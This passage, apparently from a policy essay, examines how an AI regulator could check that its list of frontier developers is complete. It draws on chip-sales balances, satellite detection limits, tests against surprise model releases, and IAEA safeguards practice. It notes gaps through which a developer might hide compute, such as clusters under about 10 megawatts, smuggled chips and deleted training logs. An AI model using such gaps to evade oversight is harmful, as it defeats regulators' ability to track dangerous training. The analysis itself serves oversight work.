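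In the farm census, USDA calls the largest operations "Must" cases because losing even one could noticeably distort the results. In 2022, it followed up each of the 125,697 Must records by mail, phone or visit instead of relying on a statistical adjustment. There are perhaps two dozen frontier developers, so a regulator should treat all of them as Must cases. An estimate of how many developers the list misses can suggest how much longer to keep looking, but it can't identify them.

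### Balancing chips sold against chips found

A developer that avoids registering and publishing still needs chips, so a regulator can start with the number of chips sold, subtract those in data centers it knows about, and try to explain the remainder.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, or 78%, to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder could be traced with more work, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very loose, since Colossus 2 is about that size.

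Locating the chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* uses an older estimate that Epoch AI had located 15% of them. The figure is now 46%, but recent progress has been slow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gave 44% for 86 sites in September 2026. Adding ten sites by December raised coverage by only two percentage points, while the world's stock of chips was also growing.

Most of the remainder probably has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts chips when the manufacturer records the revenue, which can be when they reach a server assembler. Delivery to the final customer takes more time, and installation can add weeks or months. The sales figures are also uncertain. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

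Smuggling can make the balance look better than it is. Epoch AI doesn't include smuggled chips in its figure for China, but the manufacturer still sold them to someone. They may therefore appear under the first buyer's name, and a regulator that checked only ownership would think it had accounted for them.

An invented national balance shows how much a small remainder can matter.

| | H100-equivalents |
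|---|---|
| Sold to customers in the country | 1,000,000 |
| In data centers the regulator has checked | 800,000 |
| Delivered but not yet running | 90,000 |
| In small sites confirmed by their owners | 60,000 |
| Broken or retired | 20,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

The regulator has accounted for 97% of the chips. The remaining 30,000 could train a frontier model in about seven weeks if someone had put them in one cluster, but they might not exist. If the sales figure is off by up to 5% in either direction, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to 80,000.

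To rule out a hidden frontier developer, a worldwide chip balance would have to be accurate to within about 8,000 H100s, which is one in every 2,500 of the world's chips and enough to reach 10^26 operations in six months. Epoch AI's April 2026 correction alone was more than a hundred times that number. For now, a chip balance can reveal a very large gap, but a small remainder doesn't rule out a hidden developer.

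A chip registry would make the balance more accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips is feasible because only a few companies make the essential parts. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for the ones already sold.

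They would also have to check that each known site contained only the chips its owner had declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the power a data center draws with the power it should draw given its declared chips. To look for undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes also using records from companies that supply data centers with other specialized components.

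Satellite imagery can help find data centers missing from the list only if they are large enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip site looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-meter container. Their 10-megawatt limit comes from one study, in which software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. If someone were deliberately hiding a site, they wouldn't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s going undetected.

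10,000 H100s need about five months to reach 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision, so satellites can help find most single sites that matter under current American laws. If better algorithms justified lowering the threshold tenfold, a site with 1,000 chips could cross it in the same time, and satellite images would be of little help in finding that site.

### Testing the list against surprises

Officials can also test the list whenever a strong new model is released, by checking whether its developer was already on the latest dated copy and whether they knew about the training run beforehand. If a company they had never listed releases a model that rivals the leading ones, they should find out which of their methods ought to have identified that company.

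Pilz and colleagues tested their coverage of clusters in a similar way, by looking for the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs. They found a confirmed or plausible match for 12, but they knew of three of those clusters only because the developer had described the training run, so a fair score is nine out of 25. None of the three Claude models among the 25 had a match. The dataset was therefore missing the clusters used by one of the world's best-known developers, which a test of company names alone would not have shown.

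DeepSeek's rise in January 2025 was a different kind of surprise. An official who had read the Chinese industry commitments would have known of the company, but its models were below California's compute threshold, so even a complete list of frontier developers under that law would have left it out. After a surprise, the regulator therefore needs to find out how much compute the developer used, because the search failed if the amount was above the threshold, and the definition may need changing if it was below.

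A long period without surprises is weaker evidence of a complete list than it seems. If one in seven large models came from an unlisted developer, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 20 releases in a row from listed companies. Frontier releases are infrequent enough that collecting 20 could take a year or more, and by then the list would have changed.

The test also doesn't cover models that companies never release. For these, the regulator could count other surprises, such as an employee's tip or a cloud provider's report about an unknown customer. It could also test its own methods by choosing ten training runs known only from confidential filings and asking a separate team to find them without access to those filings. If the team found only four, the regulator's failure to find unregistered developers would be very little evidence that none exist. Even if the team found all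 ten, the regulator would learn little about its ability to find companies that hide on purpose, because the ten runs all came from companies that had filed.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a duty to verify that countries' declarations of their nuclear material are both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the country says it is and still in peaceful use. It is complete if there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity in the country.

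The second question became urgent in 1991, when the agency uncovered a secret weapons program in Iraq, where it was already inspecting declared facilities. The agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should cover completeness as well, according to a timeline from the Department of Energy (2021). The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how some countries later disputed this authority. A legislature could avoid a similar dispute by giving an AI regulator explicit power to look for developers that have declared nothing.

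Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings for 137 countries that had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. So even with these powers, inspectors had reached a conclusion about undeclared material in only a little over half of the countries.

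An AI regulator could report its findings in the same way, for example by saying that it had verified the compute declarations of 12 developers but had not yet reached a conclusion about undeclared developers. This would be more honest than giving a single coverage percentage with a very wide range.

Cooperation affects how soon inspectors can reach a conclusion. The IAEA contrasts South Africa, which cooperated throughout a long and eventually successful check, with North Korea, which quickly became less cooperative once inspectors found problems. The agency could not judge whether North Korea's first declaration was complete. Similarly, a developer that opens its job logs and supplier contracts could help a regulator rule out undeclared runs, while one that answers only some questions may leave the matter unresolved for years.

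The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. A country that signs a safeguards agreement accepts inspections across its territory, whereas an AI regulator deals mostly with individual companies, some of them abroad. Nuclear material also has far fewer ordinary uses than AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. There are millions of AI chips, and the same chip can run a chatbot and train a new model on the same day.

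Past activity is also harder to prove. Particles of enriched uranium can remain in a building for years, but a finished training run leaves no trace on the chips. Inspectors would need logs, billing records or the model itself, and a company could delete or hide all of these.

The amount a regulator needs to look for is also less stable for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA (2015) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. Physics sets that amount, and it changes little over time. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so a company that had too little compute to train one when the regulator last checked may have enough a year later without buying more chips.
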